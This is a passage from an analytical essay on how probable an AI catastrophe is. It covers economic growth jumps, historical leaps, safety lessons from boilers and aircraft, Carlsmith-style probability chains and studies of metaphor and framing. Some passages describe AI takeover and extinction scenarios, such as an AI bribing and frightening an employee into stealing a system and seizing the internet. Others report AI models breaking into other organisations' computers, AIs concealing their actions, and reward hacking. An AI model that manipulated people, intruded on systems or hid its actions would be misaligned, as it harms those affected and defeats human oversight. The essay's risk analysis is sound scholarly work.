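If a third jump were of similar size, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days. That estimate uses Hanson's industrial growth rate, which is faster than the growth we see. At 3% a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double, and a similar jump would cut that to between one and two months. Hanson said only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change within the next century.

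The caution is justified because two jumps are weak evidence of a pattern. Nobody measured world output in the Stone Age, so the figures come mostly from guesses about population. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the data for most of history are too poor to distinguish sudden jumps between modes from a gradual acceleration. The acceleration also appears to have stopped for now, since the growth rate of the world's population peaked in the late 1960s and has fallen since.

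The two revolutions show that the pace of growth can change. Anyone in 1700 who extrapolated from the previous five thousand years would have been badly wrong about the next three hundred. But the revolutions don't show when another jump would come, or identify a mechanism that would necessarily operate in AI. METR's finding concerns one possible mechanism, research that speeds itself up. Yet a doubling in the rate at which one company improves its models is far smaller than Hanson's jumps, and better models are not the same as a larger economy.

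Farming and industry made humanity as a whole more numerous and more powerful, so faster growth does not in itself amount to catastrophe. But both were disastrous for many of the people who adopted them late. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers across most of the world, and industrial states conquered much of the non-industrial world. The winners in every case were people, and the economic record contains no example of growth produced mostly by machines. People would keep control of such growth only if they controlled the machines.

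### Ten sudden leaps

A sudden leap is different from a faster trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts studied leaps using records for 38 trends, such as bridge length, explosive power and the time it took to send a message across the Atlantic. For each new record, they calculated how many years the earlier trend would have needed to reach the same level. They found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once, and another 53 that were smaller or less certain.

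The first atomic bombs are the most striking of the ten. They raised the energy released per unit of weight by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. The list also includes the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, the enormous steamship *Great Eastern*, and a material that became superconducting at far higher temperatures than any before it.

Unlike most comparisons in the debate, this study includes trends where nothing dramatic happened. About a third of the trends had at least one large leap, and on average a trend had one for every thousand years of records. Because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain leaps, the true rate is probably lower. A large leap in any single measure of AI ability in a given year would therefore be a surprise, which supports Collier's expectation of continuous progress. But AI has many such measures, and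 nobody knows which matters most for a takeover.

A leap on one measure can also matter less than it seems. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that the first atomic bombs were a leap in destruction per dollar, because they were so expensive to develop. Similarly, an AI might score far higher than earlier systems on some test but cost too much to use widely, or still lack an ability it needed.

More importantly, the rarity of such leaps in the historical record doesn't protect us from dangerously fast progress, which can happen without them. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. AI Impacts would not have counted that one extra year as even a small leap. If, purely for illustration, the pace kept doubling every year, four years of work would bring 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 years of progress at the old rate, without a leap at any point. People would have warning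 at every stage but less and less time to act on it.

### Learning from explosions

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that companies have often competed by neglecting safety until regulation stopped them, and they give steamboats as one example. Owners wanted speed, so engineers ran boilers at high pressure, and poor iron or too little water could make a boiler burst. By 1848, 233 steamboat explosions had killed 2,563 people, according to an official American estimate. Congress passed a weak law in 1838. Deaths from explosions fell after it passed a much stronger one in 1852, which limited pressure and required inspectors to test boilers and engineers to hold licences.

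Safety improved slowly and unevenly, though. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi after a hurried repair. The boat was carrying more than 2,000 people, over five times its legal limit, and more than 1,100 died. Boilers on land kept exploding for decades. One destroyed a shoe factory in Massachusetts in 1905, killing 58 people. American engineers didn't publish a standard code for boilers until 1915, more than a century after the first commercial steamboat.

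Aviation has a better record. In 1959, American airlines had about 40 fatal accidents for every million jet departures. Within ten years they had fewer than two, and the rate is now about 0.1. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated that worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, one died for every 13.7 million, so flying had become about 39 times safer.

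Investigators achieved much of this by studying accidents in detail. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners in commercial service, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months of each other, and airlines stopped flying the model. Engineers put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure to simulate repeated flights until the metal cracked. They traced the failure to metal fatigue, and later designs allowed for it.

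This way of learning works only if people survive the accident, can find its cause, and are able and willing to take similar machines out of service while they look. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, regulators let other 737 MAXs keep flying. A second crash five months later killed 157 more.

Some AI accidents meet these requirements. After its models broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, Anthropic investigated, published its findings and trained later models to behave better. Kapoor and Narayanan also describe how Cruise, a self-driving car company with a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. But they contrast cars with social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm, and regulators have been slow to act. An AI that concealed its actions would be harder to investigate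 than either cars or social media.

The remaining problem is an accident that nobody survives. Suppose that an industry needs 100 accidents to learn how to build a machine safely, and that each has the same small chance of being final. The chance of getting through all 100 is then:

| Chance that an accident is final | Chance of surviving all 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% |
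| 1 in 50 | 13% |

These numbers are invented, and the assumption of equal chances is unrealistic. If the early accidents involve weak systems, they may have no chance of being final, and developers could learn most of what they need from them. If the most serious faults appear only in systems strong enough to defeat people, developers won't learn about those faults from early accidents. Engineers can also learn without accidents, as the Manhattan Project's physicists did when they calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but they need a theory good enough to support the calculation.

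The history of boilers and aircraft shows that people can make a dangerous machine many times safer when each failure is limited and visible. It is no basis for estimating what share of AI accidents would be impossible to recover from, because engineers could still improve the designs after even the worst boiler explosion or plane crash.

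## How can an argument get from possible to probable?

The comparisons in the earlier sections mostly show that something can happen. A few hundred invaders can end up ruling an empire, training can produce goals that nobody intended, and engineers can make a deadly machine safe. Anyone who concludes from such a comparison that an AI catastrophe is likely, or unlikely, needs some way of turning it into a number. The mathematics is simple and hardly anyone disputes it, but people disagree about the inputs.

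### What an existence proof changes

An existence proof only rules out a probability of zero. How much it changes a person's estimate depends on why that estimate was low.

Suppose someone is 90% sure that a mind without a body could never gain power over the physical world. They think that if it could, the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 20%, so their overall estimate is 10% × 20%, or 2%. Then they accept the point of the hominid-god parable, that a mind can act through tools and other creatures. Their estimate rises tenfold to 20%, but the 20% comes from their own earlier opinion, not from the parable. The parable wouldn't change the estimate of someone who had never thought a body was necessary.

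### How far an analogy should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 2 to 19, which is a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5%.

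| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 5% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 6% | 55% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 67% |
| 5 | 21% | 83% |
| 19 | 50% | 95% |

Moving somebody all the way from 5% to 95% takes a ratio of 361.

Most analogies have a likelihood ratio close to 1, because people could have found a fitting one whether or not AI was dangerous. Humans displaced other apes long before anyone built a computer, so worried people could point to chimpanzees even if AI were harmless, just as optimists could point to dogs and aircraft if it were deadly. If the chance of finding an alarming comparison is 95% when AI is dangerous and 90% when it isn't, the ratio is 1.06, and finding one should raise a 5% estimate of danger to 5.3%.

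The ratio can be higher if the source case could have turned out differently and nobody chose it because of its outcome. AI Impacts came closer than most to meeting these conditions when it counted trends without sudden leaps as well as those with them.

We can't simply add analogies together, either. Gorillas, chimpanzees and Neanderthals all lost ground to Homo sapiens, so the three cases are largely one piece of evidence. Someone who counted one fact as five independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would wrongly go from 5% to 63%.

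An analogy is more useful when it suggests a mechanism that researchers can look for. The evolution analogy suggests that training might give AI systems aims that merely correlate with high scores. Experiments on reward hacking then tested part of that idea on real systems. Because the results could have been different, they warrant a larger likelihood ratio than the analogy that suggested the experiments.

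### Multiplying the steps

The case for catastrophe is a conjunctive argument, meaning that every step has to hold. We find its overall probability by multiplying the chance of the first step by the chance of the second if the first holds, then by the chance of the third if the first two hold, and so on.

The best-known attempt is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first circulated in 2021. He estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 from six premises. The last column of the table gives the running product.

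| Premise | Chance if the earlier ones hold | Chance that all so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Building such an AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
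| Some AIs in use do seek power in this way and cause enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the numbers subjective and unstable. He thought he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that didn't fit every premise, and said that a date later than 2070 would raise the figure. In May 2022 he revised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

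Small increases in the individual chances can double the product. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%, and few people could say with confidence that 46% was wrong and 40% was right. Someone who now considers the first two premises certain gets almost 10% without changing the other four.

A critic of Yudkowsky and Soares' book made a similar estimate with five steps. He gave a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, and a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough. If it doesn't, he thought better methods had a 70% chance of working. If those failed too, there was a 60% chance that some alarming near miss would lead people to shut the technology down, and finally a 20% chance that the AI wouldn't be able to defeat humanity. The chance that every protection fails is:

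90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80% ≈ 2.6%

He had earlier put the last factor at 70% but raised it after learning that an AI model could probably run on a home computer. The result covers only AIs acting against people's wishes. He estimated about an 8% chance that AI would be used to destroy or permanently disempower humanity in other ways.

The critic calls himself a rosy optimist by the standards of people who have studied the subject, yet he finds 2.6% terrifying. He also shows that it is hard to get close to certainty, since a reader who thinks each of the five steps has a 90% chance of going wrong should put the chance of catastrophe at only 59%.

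The second 30% is the weak point, because if ordinary training failed to make an AI safe, the likely reason is that alignment is hard, which would make better methods more likely to fail too. In the extreme case, better methods always fail when ordinary training does, so the second 30% becomes 100% and the total rises to 8.6%. The critic says he allowed for this dependence, but it is difficult to know whether he allowed for enough.

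### Is there a multiple-stage fallacy?

Yudkowsky thinks this way of reasoning is misleading. His example, in the Alignment Forum's entry *multiple stage fallacy*, is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six halves gives 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

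Yudkowsky thinks the mistake was to keep the later chances at 50% even assuming Trump had already won four times, because a candidate who does that is probably much stronger than he looked. He doesn't say that 2% was necessarily a bad forecast in August.

Two other errors lower the final probability. People are reluctant to give a step 95% even when that is the right number, so splitting a claim into more steps makes it look less likely. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and twenty give 1%. People also list steps that the outcome doesn't require. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method, and says he never has.

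That goes too far. The multiplication is correct as long as the chances are conditional and every step is necessary. Someone who refuses to break a question into steps still has to guess at the whole, and the same biases can affect that guess and be harder to see. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) discusses the opposite error, people's alleged failure to multiply the chances in a chain of independent events. Ten steps that each have a 90% chance of success will all succeed only 35% of the time, which is lower than many people expect.

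Carlsmith avoided the most obvious of these mistakes. He estimated the probability of each premise given the earlier ones, and raised his overall estimate to allow for routes to catastrophe that his premises left out. It is harder to tell whether he was too reluctant to assign high probabilities. The choice of premises is also partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the argument with somewhat different premises, including that some AIs will know whether they are in training or in use.

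A good way to test the probability assigned to a step is to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. In Carlsmith's fourth premise, AIs have sought power and done something like a trillion dollars of damage. He puts the chance that humanity then loses control for good at 40%. If we lived in that world, we might raise that estimate because alignment had proved difficult, or lower it because governments would be far more alarmed than they are now. So even the direction of the correction is uncertain, whereas Trump's early victories made it obvious how to correct Silver's forecast.

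Yudkowsky's allies also sometimes rely on conjunctions. Rob Bensinger, who works at his institute, listed five claims that he thought MacAskill needed to be true for AI to go well, including that researchers have enough time, that the most careful companies make no serious mistakes, and that the least careful ones behave responsibly. Bensinger said that the list wasn't unlikely to be true just because it had five claims, but he doubted that anyone could be more than 90% confident in all of them together. MacAskill replied that Bensinger had misread him and that he believed several of the claims no more than Bensinger did. He also pointed out that the book had not argued for a 10% chance of ruin.

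### Many roads to the same place

Optimists tend to present catastrophe as a chain that can break anywhere. Pessimists often present it as a disjunctive argument, in which only one of several routes has to work. If there are five independent routes and each has a 5% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

Independence matters here too. If all five routes happen exactly when the same unlikely condition is met, the chance that at least one happens is still 5%.

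*disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how listing many routes to an outcome can make it look too probable, the opposite of the error that listing many steps can cause. If we slightly overestimate the probability of each route, a long enough list will make any outcome look probable. Someone could divide "the AI releases a virus" into ten versions with different viruses, give each version 5%, and get a total of about 40%, even though dividing it doesn't change the actual risk.

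*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) has the most careful list of routes to human extinction involving AI. Andrew Critch is an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2026. They wanted to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone. They sort every possible case by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and tell a story for each.

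| Who intends to kill | How it happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots win legal rights and outnumber people as workers and voters. Solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve. |
| States | Countries program drone fleets to retaliate automatically when a rival crosses a line. One violation sets off another until the war is global. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments. One releases a deadly germ and keeps the vaccine to bargain with. |
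| Individuals | Small groups who want humanity dead rehearse their attacks in simulated worlds until they have removed the flaws. |
| An AI | A social media AI bribes and frightens an employee into stealing a more capable system, and the two seize control of the internet. |

The list is complete, because any killing is either intended or not, and the four kinds of actor who might intend it cover the rest. But we could sort the ways bicycles might exterminate humanity into the same five categories. A complete list shows where any probability must lie, but not how much there is. Critch and Tsimerman don't attach probabilities to their stories, and present them as possibilities that people can work to avoid.

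Each story also depends on several events all happening. In the one about companies, robots must first be able to do almost any human job, legislatures must fail to agree on rules, employees must become more loyal to their firm than to their country, and the germ must spread worldwide after the bargaining fails. These details help readers imagine how a catastrophe could happen, but each one makes that exact story less likely.

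Sceptics can exploit this. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens with the passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI infects almost everyone with biological weapons and sets them off with a chemical spray. He heads the section "Really? Really?" and notes that Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, has put the chance that AI will extinguish humanity at between one in five and one in three. Readers are right to find the chemical spray improbable, but Alexander's estimate covers every way AI might kill everyone, not just this one. Doubt about one scenario is a good reason to lower the estimate only if the others depend on the same doubtful assumption, such as that an AI could build weapons without anybody noticing.

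### Asking how we would survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reverse the usual question. These three philosophers think that stories of destruction always sound speculative, so they ask sceptics to explain how humanity survives instead. They describe four ways:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
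- Extremely powerful AIs exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy us.
- Some of them do want to destroy us, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity needs only one of these four protections to work, so the chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail. Each percentage below assumes that the protections to its left have failed.

| Outlook | Scientific barrier | Ban | Safe goals | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
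|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Trusts alignment most | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Trusts a ban most | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates of the chance that each survival story fails differ by a factor of only nine. Cappelen and colleagues argue that the strong optimist is unreasonable, because every story faces serious difficulties, and that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who gives an 80% chance that a barrier or a ban will stop extremely powerful AI must still be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would prevent destruction if it were built, to keep the total risk below 5%.

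The arithmetic is the same as before, even though the question sounds new. Destruction still requires all four protections to fail, and the critic used much the same method to estimate 2.6%. A fifth protection with a 50% chance of working would cut the moderate optimist's 6.25% to about 3%. The answer therefore still depends on how finely we divide the protections and on whether one failure makes the next more likely.

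The time span matters even more. Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity survives for a few thousand years, whereas Carlsmith stopped at 2070. In their case against oversight, they rightly point out that small risks add up. A risk of one in a thousand each year leaves a 98% chance of surviving twenty years, but only about a 5% chance of surviving three thousand. This reasoning depends on the yearly risk never falling close to zero. They argue that it won't, because whenever developers have a safe AI they will be tempted to build a more powerful one.

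They argue that preventing small accidents could make a final disaster more likely, because an accident might persuade governments to impose a ban, which is one of the four ways to survive. They cite the *Hindenburg*, whose fire ended the age of passenger airships, and the Three Mile Island accident, which set back nuclear power in the United States although nobody was injured. They admit that other technologies kill millions without being banned, and that the lessons of these accidents have not had to last a thousand years.

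### Who has to prove what?

Cappelen and colleagues say they want to move the burden of proof to the sceptics. Assigning a burden of proof makes sense in court, where one side has to win even if the evidence is poor, and in licensing, where a drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it. But it can't establish how probable something is. If neither side can prove its case, the sensible conclusion is a wide range of estimates, rather than the view of whichever side didn't bear the burden.

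Claims about the default outcome can hide a similar move. One common counting argument is that AI will be misaligned by default because there are vastly more strange goals than goals that match what humans want, so a goal picked at random would almost certainly be bad for people.

But training doesn't pick goals at random. Almost no arrangement of a car's parts will drive, yet car factories mostly produce cars that do. Suppose there are a million bad goals and only ten good ones. If each is equally likely, the chance of a good one is about one in 100,000. If training is a million times more likely to produce each good goal than each bad one, the chance is about 91%. The number of good and bad goals is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about training. Laplace's rule had the same weakness, because it treated every possible rate as equally likely.

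Quintin Pope and the researcher Nora Belrose made a sharper objection in 2024. Most of the ways a neural network could fit its training examples would give nonsense on new ones, so a counting argument implies that networks should hardly ever work on new examples, but they often do. Defenders can reply that the count should be weighted by how easily training finds each goal. That is a better argument, but it is no longer about how many bad goals there are, and it needs evidence about how training behaves.

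People who agree that AIs don't form goals at random can still disagree about whether those goals will be good or bad. The critic who arrived at 2.6% expects friendly goals, because companies reward friendly behaviour. Cappelen and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that companies will train AIs to serve some people at the expense of others, because companies want AI workers that will help them beat their competitors.

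Richards and colleagues start from the opposite default in a 2023 essay, calling extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario". They say that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment, and that none of these applies to current AI. Because an AI depends on people for power and chips, they expect it to protect us, much as we have reason to protect the plants that make our oxygen. They also deny that intelligence decides which species survive. Around 370 million years ago, the spread of land plants probably changed the atmosphere and helped kill three quarters of all species, including many that were more intelligent than plants.

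The plants are a good counterexample to the idea that the cleverer species always wins, but they are not very reassuring, because they show that something with no intelligence can cause a mass extinction. The words "as it stands" leave a more serious gap. Machines' dependence on humans protects us only while it lasts, so Richards and colleagues are relying on people to step in before machines can manage alone.

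*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out that expectation as a formal argument. A dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints, such as people building it, giving it control of its own resources and letting it near weapons. People can step in at each checkpoint, so they can prevent the disaster. Pinker put it more briefly some years ago, when he said that "don't build one" was the way to deal with a doomsday computer.

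Even if all of this is true, it shows only that people could prevent a disaster. The dispute is over the fourth step in the case for catastrophe, which is whether they will. The checkpoints also aren't independent, since a rivalry that pushed governments past one would probably push them past the next.

Swoboda and colleagues put little trust in any checkpoint that comes after somebody has built a superintelligence. By definition, it would be better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could make money on financial markets or talk people into helping it. The question is then whether anyone will get past the earlier checkpoints and build such a machine.

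They examine two other popular arguments. One, for which they find little evidence, is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The other is that we can deal with AI risk by guarding against ordinary human carelessness and malice. Both are about where to spend money and attention, so neither would show that a catastrophe is less probable, even if it succeeded.

### With present techniques, or ever?

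Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research recommends Yudkowsky and Soares' book to general readers, but he objects that it switches between two claims. Sometimes it claims that everyone would die if anyone built a superintelligence with techniques like today's. Elsewhere, including in its title, it leaves out the qualification about techniques. Shlegeris is quite sympathetic to the narrower claim.

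He says the book needs one of two further premises to get from the narrower claim to its title. Either somebody builds superintelligence in a world much like the present one, or the world changes first but the changes don't help. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the second premise and say almost nothing to defend it. By the time somebody builds superintelligence, researchers might have had years of practice with powerful AIs that misbehaved in noticeable ways, and might have many such AIs working for them.

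The extra premise makes a large difference. Suppose a superintelligence built with current techniques would have a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe, and there is a 50% chance that techniques will have improved enough to cut this to 20%. The overall risk is then about 58%, which is still appalling but far from the certainty in the title.

Bensinger does not think a gradual approach would help much. He compares it to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. The comparison assumes that both falls are fatal, which Shlegeris doubts. If the gradual route is more like a flight of stairs, its total height matters much less. Richards and colleagues argue too quickly in the opposite direction, from what AI can't do now to what it is unlikely ever to do.

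### A mathematician works through the layers

Many people meet these arguments as a string of objections and replies. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) describes what that is like for an intelligent newcomer. He had always worried more about climate change. When Tsimerman asked him to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, he agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

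Gowers pictures the debate as layers. The objections that occur to everyone at first are at the bottom, followed by the standard replies, then the replies to those. He finds it disheartening when people who deny climate change repeat a bottom-layer argument that others answered long ago, and he realised that his own arguments about AI had been of this kind. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. His main argument then was roughly that an AI would need to have wants to want to kill us.

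One reply to that objection is that a chess engine plays to win without wanting anything in the human sense, so an AI need not have feelings to pursue a goal. A skeptic can answer that the engine's goal is limited to the game. But companies now train AI agents to carry out long tasks in the real world. The skeptic can respond that finishing a task is still very different from wanting to run the world. The exchange can continue, but it is now about what training produces, and evidence can help answer that question.

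Working through the layers of argument can give a false impression of progress towards one side. When somebody refutes an objection, we should return to roughly the estimate we had before we heard it. A reader who watches Yudkowsky answer twenty bad objections learns that those objections fail, but doesn't gain twenty pieces of evidence for the danger. The same applies when a sceptic refutes twenty bad arguments for doom. Gowers seems to understand this. He hopes to persuade readers to take the problem seriously, but says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk.

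### When 5% and 95% lead to the same action

One of Gowers' reasons for helping doesn't depend on knowing the probability. If mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, he says, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, since about 8.2 billion people are alive. The figure is the same whether they reduce the chance from 5% to 4.9% or from 95% to 94.9%.

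A decision depends on how likely the disaster is, how much an action reduces the risk, and what is lost by taking it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a catastrophe is a loss of 100 units. A programme of safety research means a loss of 0.1 units and removes a tenth of the risk. A worldwide halt to advanced AI means a loss of 10 units, mostly in forgone benefits, and removes half the risk.

| Action | Cost | Benefit if the risk is 5% | Benefit if the risk is 95% |
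|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 0.1 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Worldwide halt | 10 | 2.5 | 47.5 |

On these numbers, both people should pay for the research, but only the one at 95% should want the halt. MacAskill disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares in much the same way. MacAskill, whose range includes 5%, wants to try everything that might help a little, including ways to slow AI down later. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop AI development now. MacAskill worries that their message will persuade people that anything short of a halt is pointless. He recalls a potential donor who could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety but thought it meant stopping AI, which the donor considered a stupid idea.

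The two sides also disagree about which measures would work, and changing the probability would not resolve this. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that ordinary safety research can't prevent the disaster, its benefit in the table falls to zero. If a halt would let reckless developers catch up with careful ones, as MacAskill fears, it might remove far less than half of the risk. Someone could put the risk at 5% and still favour a halt if they thought it would sacrifice little and nothing else would help.

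Richards and colleagues object that this kind of reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of hell outweighs everything else because hell is infinitely bad. Their warning is sound for infinite losses and tiny probabilities. It doesn't apply to a probability of 5%, or to the table above, where the loss is finite and the halt fails the test at 5%. They also suspect that most AI researchers would refuse to stop their work, and infer that the researchers don't really believe the danger is close. This inference is weak, because a researcher at one company may believe the risk is 10% and carry on, expecting competitors to create the same risk anyway. Axios reported that by September 2026 the question of why companies were racing ahead despite such odds had reached lawmakers and investors.

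Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, complains that when other philosophers confidently dismiss the risk, he usually can't tell whether they think it is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it isn't. Evidence about AI systems could change the first view, which is a factual claim, but no analogy or experiment could settle the second, which is about what makes a risk worth attention.

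## Do analogies and stories change the probabilities people give?

Most comparisons should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger, but in practice they may change it more. Since the 1980s, psychologists have run experiments on how stories, metaphors and historical parallels affect judgement, mostly with questions unrelated to AI. Few asked for a probability. More often, people chose a policy or said how worried they were.

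### Adding a cause to a forecast

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The longer version can't be more probable, because every case of invasion and suspension is also a case of suspension. But the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the longer version and 0.14% for the shorter.

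The added detail seems to persuade people when it looks like a cause. In another of their experiments, 58% of students thought a man picked at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the equivalent mistake. Even with a chance to win $25 by betting on a sequence of die rolls, 65% of students chose a sequence that contained one of the other options, and so could not be more likely than that option. Explaining the problem clearly helped more. When the researchers set out the right and wrong arguments side by side, 76% of a new group picked the right one.

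Stories about AI catastrophe usually consist of causes and effects, so we should expect them to inflate probability estimates. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky draws this lesson from the Istanbul result and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds. The same warning applies to the story of Sable in his book with Soares, although they don't rest their argument on its details.

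The Istanbul result has a more charitable interpretation. No forecaster saw both versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Those who saw the shorter version may not have thought of Poland, while the longer version reminded the others of a real danger. In that case, the mistake was the low estimate of 0.14%. The experiment can't show which group was further from the truth. Similarly, a story about AI might correct an oversight in one reader and mislead another.

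The wording of the question matters too. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins examines the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many of these biases disappear when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's own data partly support him. When they asked what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of people made the error of giving the second group a higher figure. When they asked for numbers of men out of 100 instead, 25% did. This remedy is harder to use for AI, because there aren't a hundred civilisations to count, and anyone who imagines a hundred futures has to decide what happens in them.

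### Is crime a beast or a virus?

The best-known experiments on metaphor concern crime in an invented city called Addison. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the students who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The others mostly proposed social reforms, such as better schools.

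Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, while most pointed to the crime figures. If the same thing happens with AI, someone might sincerely attribute their estimate to the evidence even though a comparison with gorillas also influenced it.

In further experiments, changing a single word at the start of the report was enough to produce a similar gap. But when people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report with no metaphor, their proposals didn't differ. Putting the metaphor at the end of the report also didn't affect which information people wanted to look into. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people interpret what they read next.

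Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, then failed to reproduce the effect. The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of their four experiments, which had 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 participants. The researchers added a version of the report that called crime simply a problem, and in the first two experiments they also recorded people's preferences beforehand. In those two, reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the report used.

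Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the meaning of one answer had changed. Earlier studies had counted neighbourhood watch programmes as enforcement, but by 2014 people rated them as closer to social reform. They combined the data from their new experiment with data from the largest of the failed replications. Under the old classification, the virus metaphor appeared to make people favour enforcement, but under the new one the beast metaphor did, with 34.0% of the people who read it choosing enforcement, compared with 29.6% of those who read the virus metaphor.

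They used a separate survey to justify the change, but a result that reverses when one answer moves between categories is not very robust. Their next experiment is more convincing because it left out neighbourhood watch and offered a choice between police patrols and education.

| Experiment | People | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 485 | 74% | 56% |
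| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, largest experiment, first choices | 1,026, a third of whom saw neither metaphor | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two options only | 521 | 61.0% | 53.4% |

So the effect may be real, but it is probably less than half as large as it first seemed. Research on other political topics also points to small effects. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. On average, a metaphorical message moved people 0.11 standard deviations further in the intended direction than a plain one did. This means a randomly chosen reader of a metaphorical message would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of a plain one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if metaphors had no effect.

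Individual metaphorical words had almost no effect (0.04), while describing a whole issue in terms of something else, such as covering an election as a game, had a larger one (0.22). Comparing AI to a second intelligent species is an example of the broader kind. Metaphors also affected beliefs, such as how threatening something is, more than attitudes to policies (0.29 against 0.10). Since a probability of catastrophe is a belief, the studies of crime policy may understate how much a metaphor could change it. But Brugman and colleagues found signs that studies with small or negative results were less likely to be published, which would make all these averages somewhat too high.

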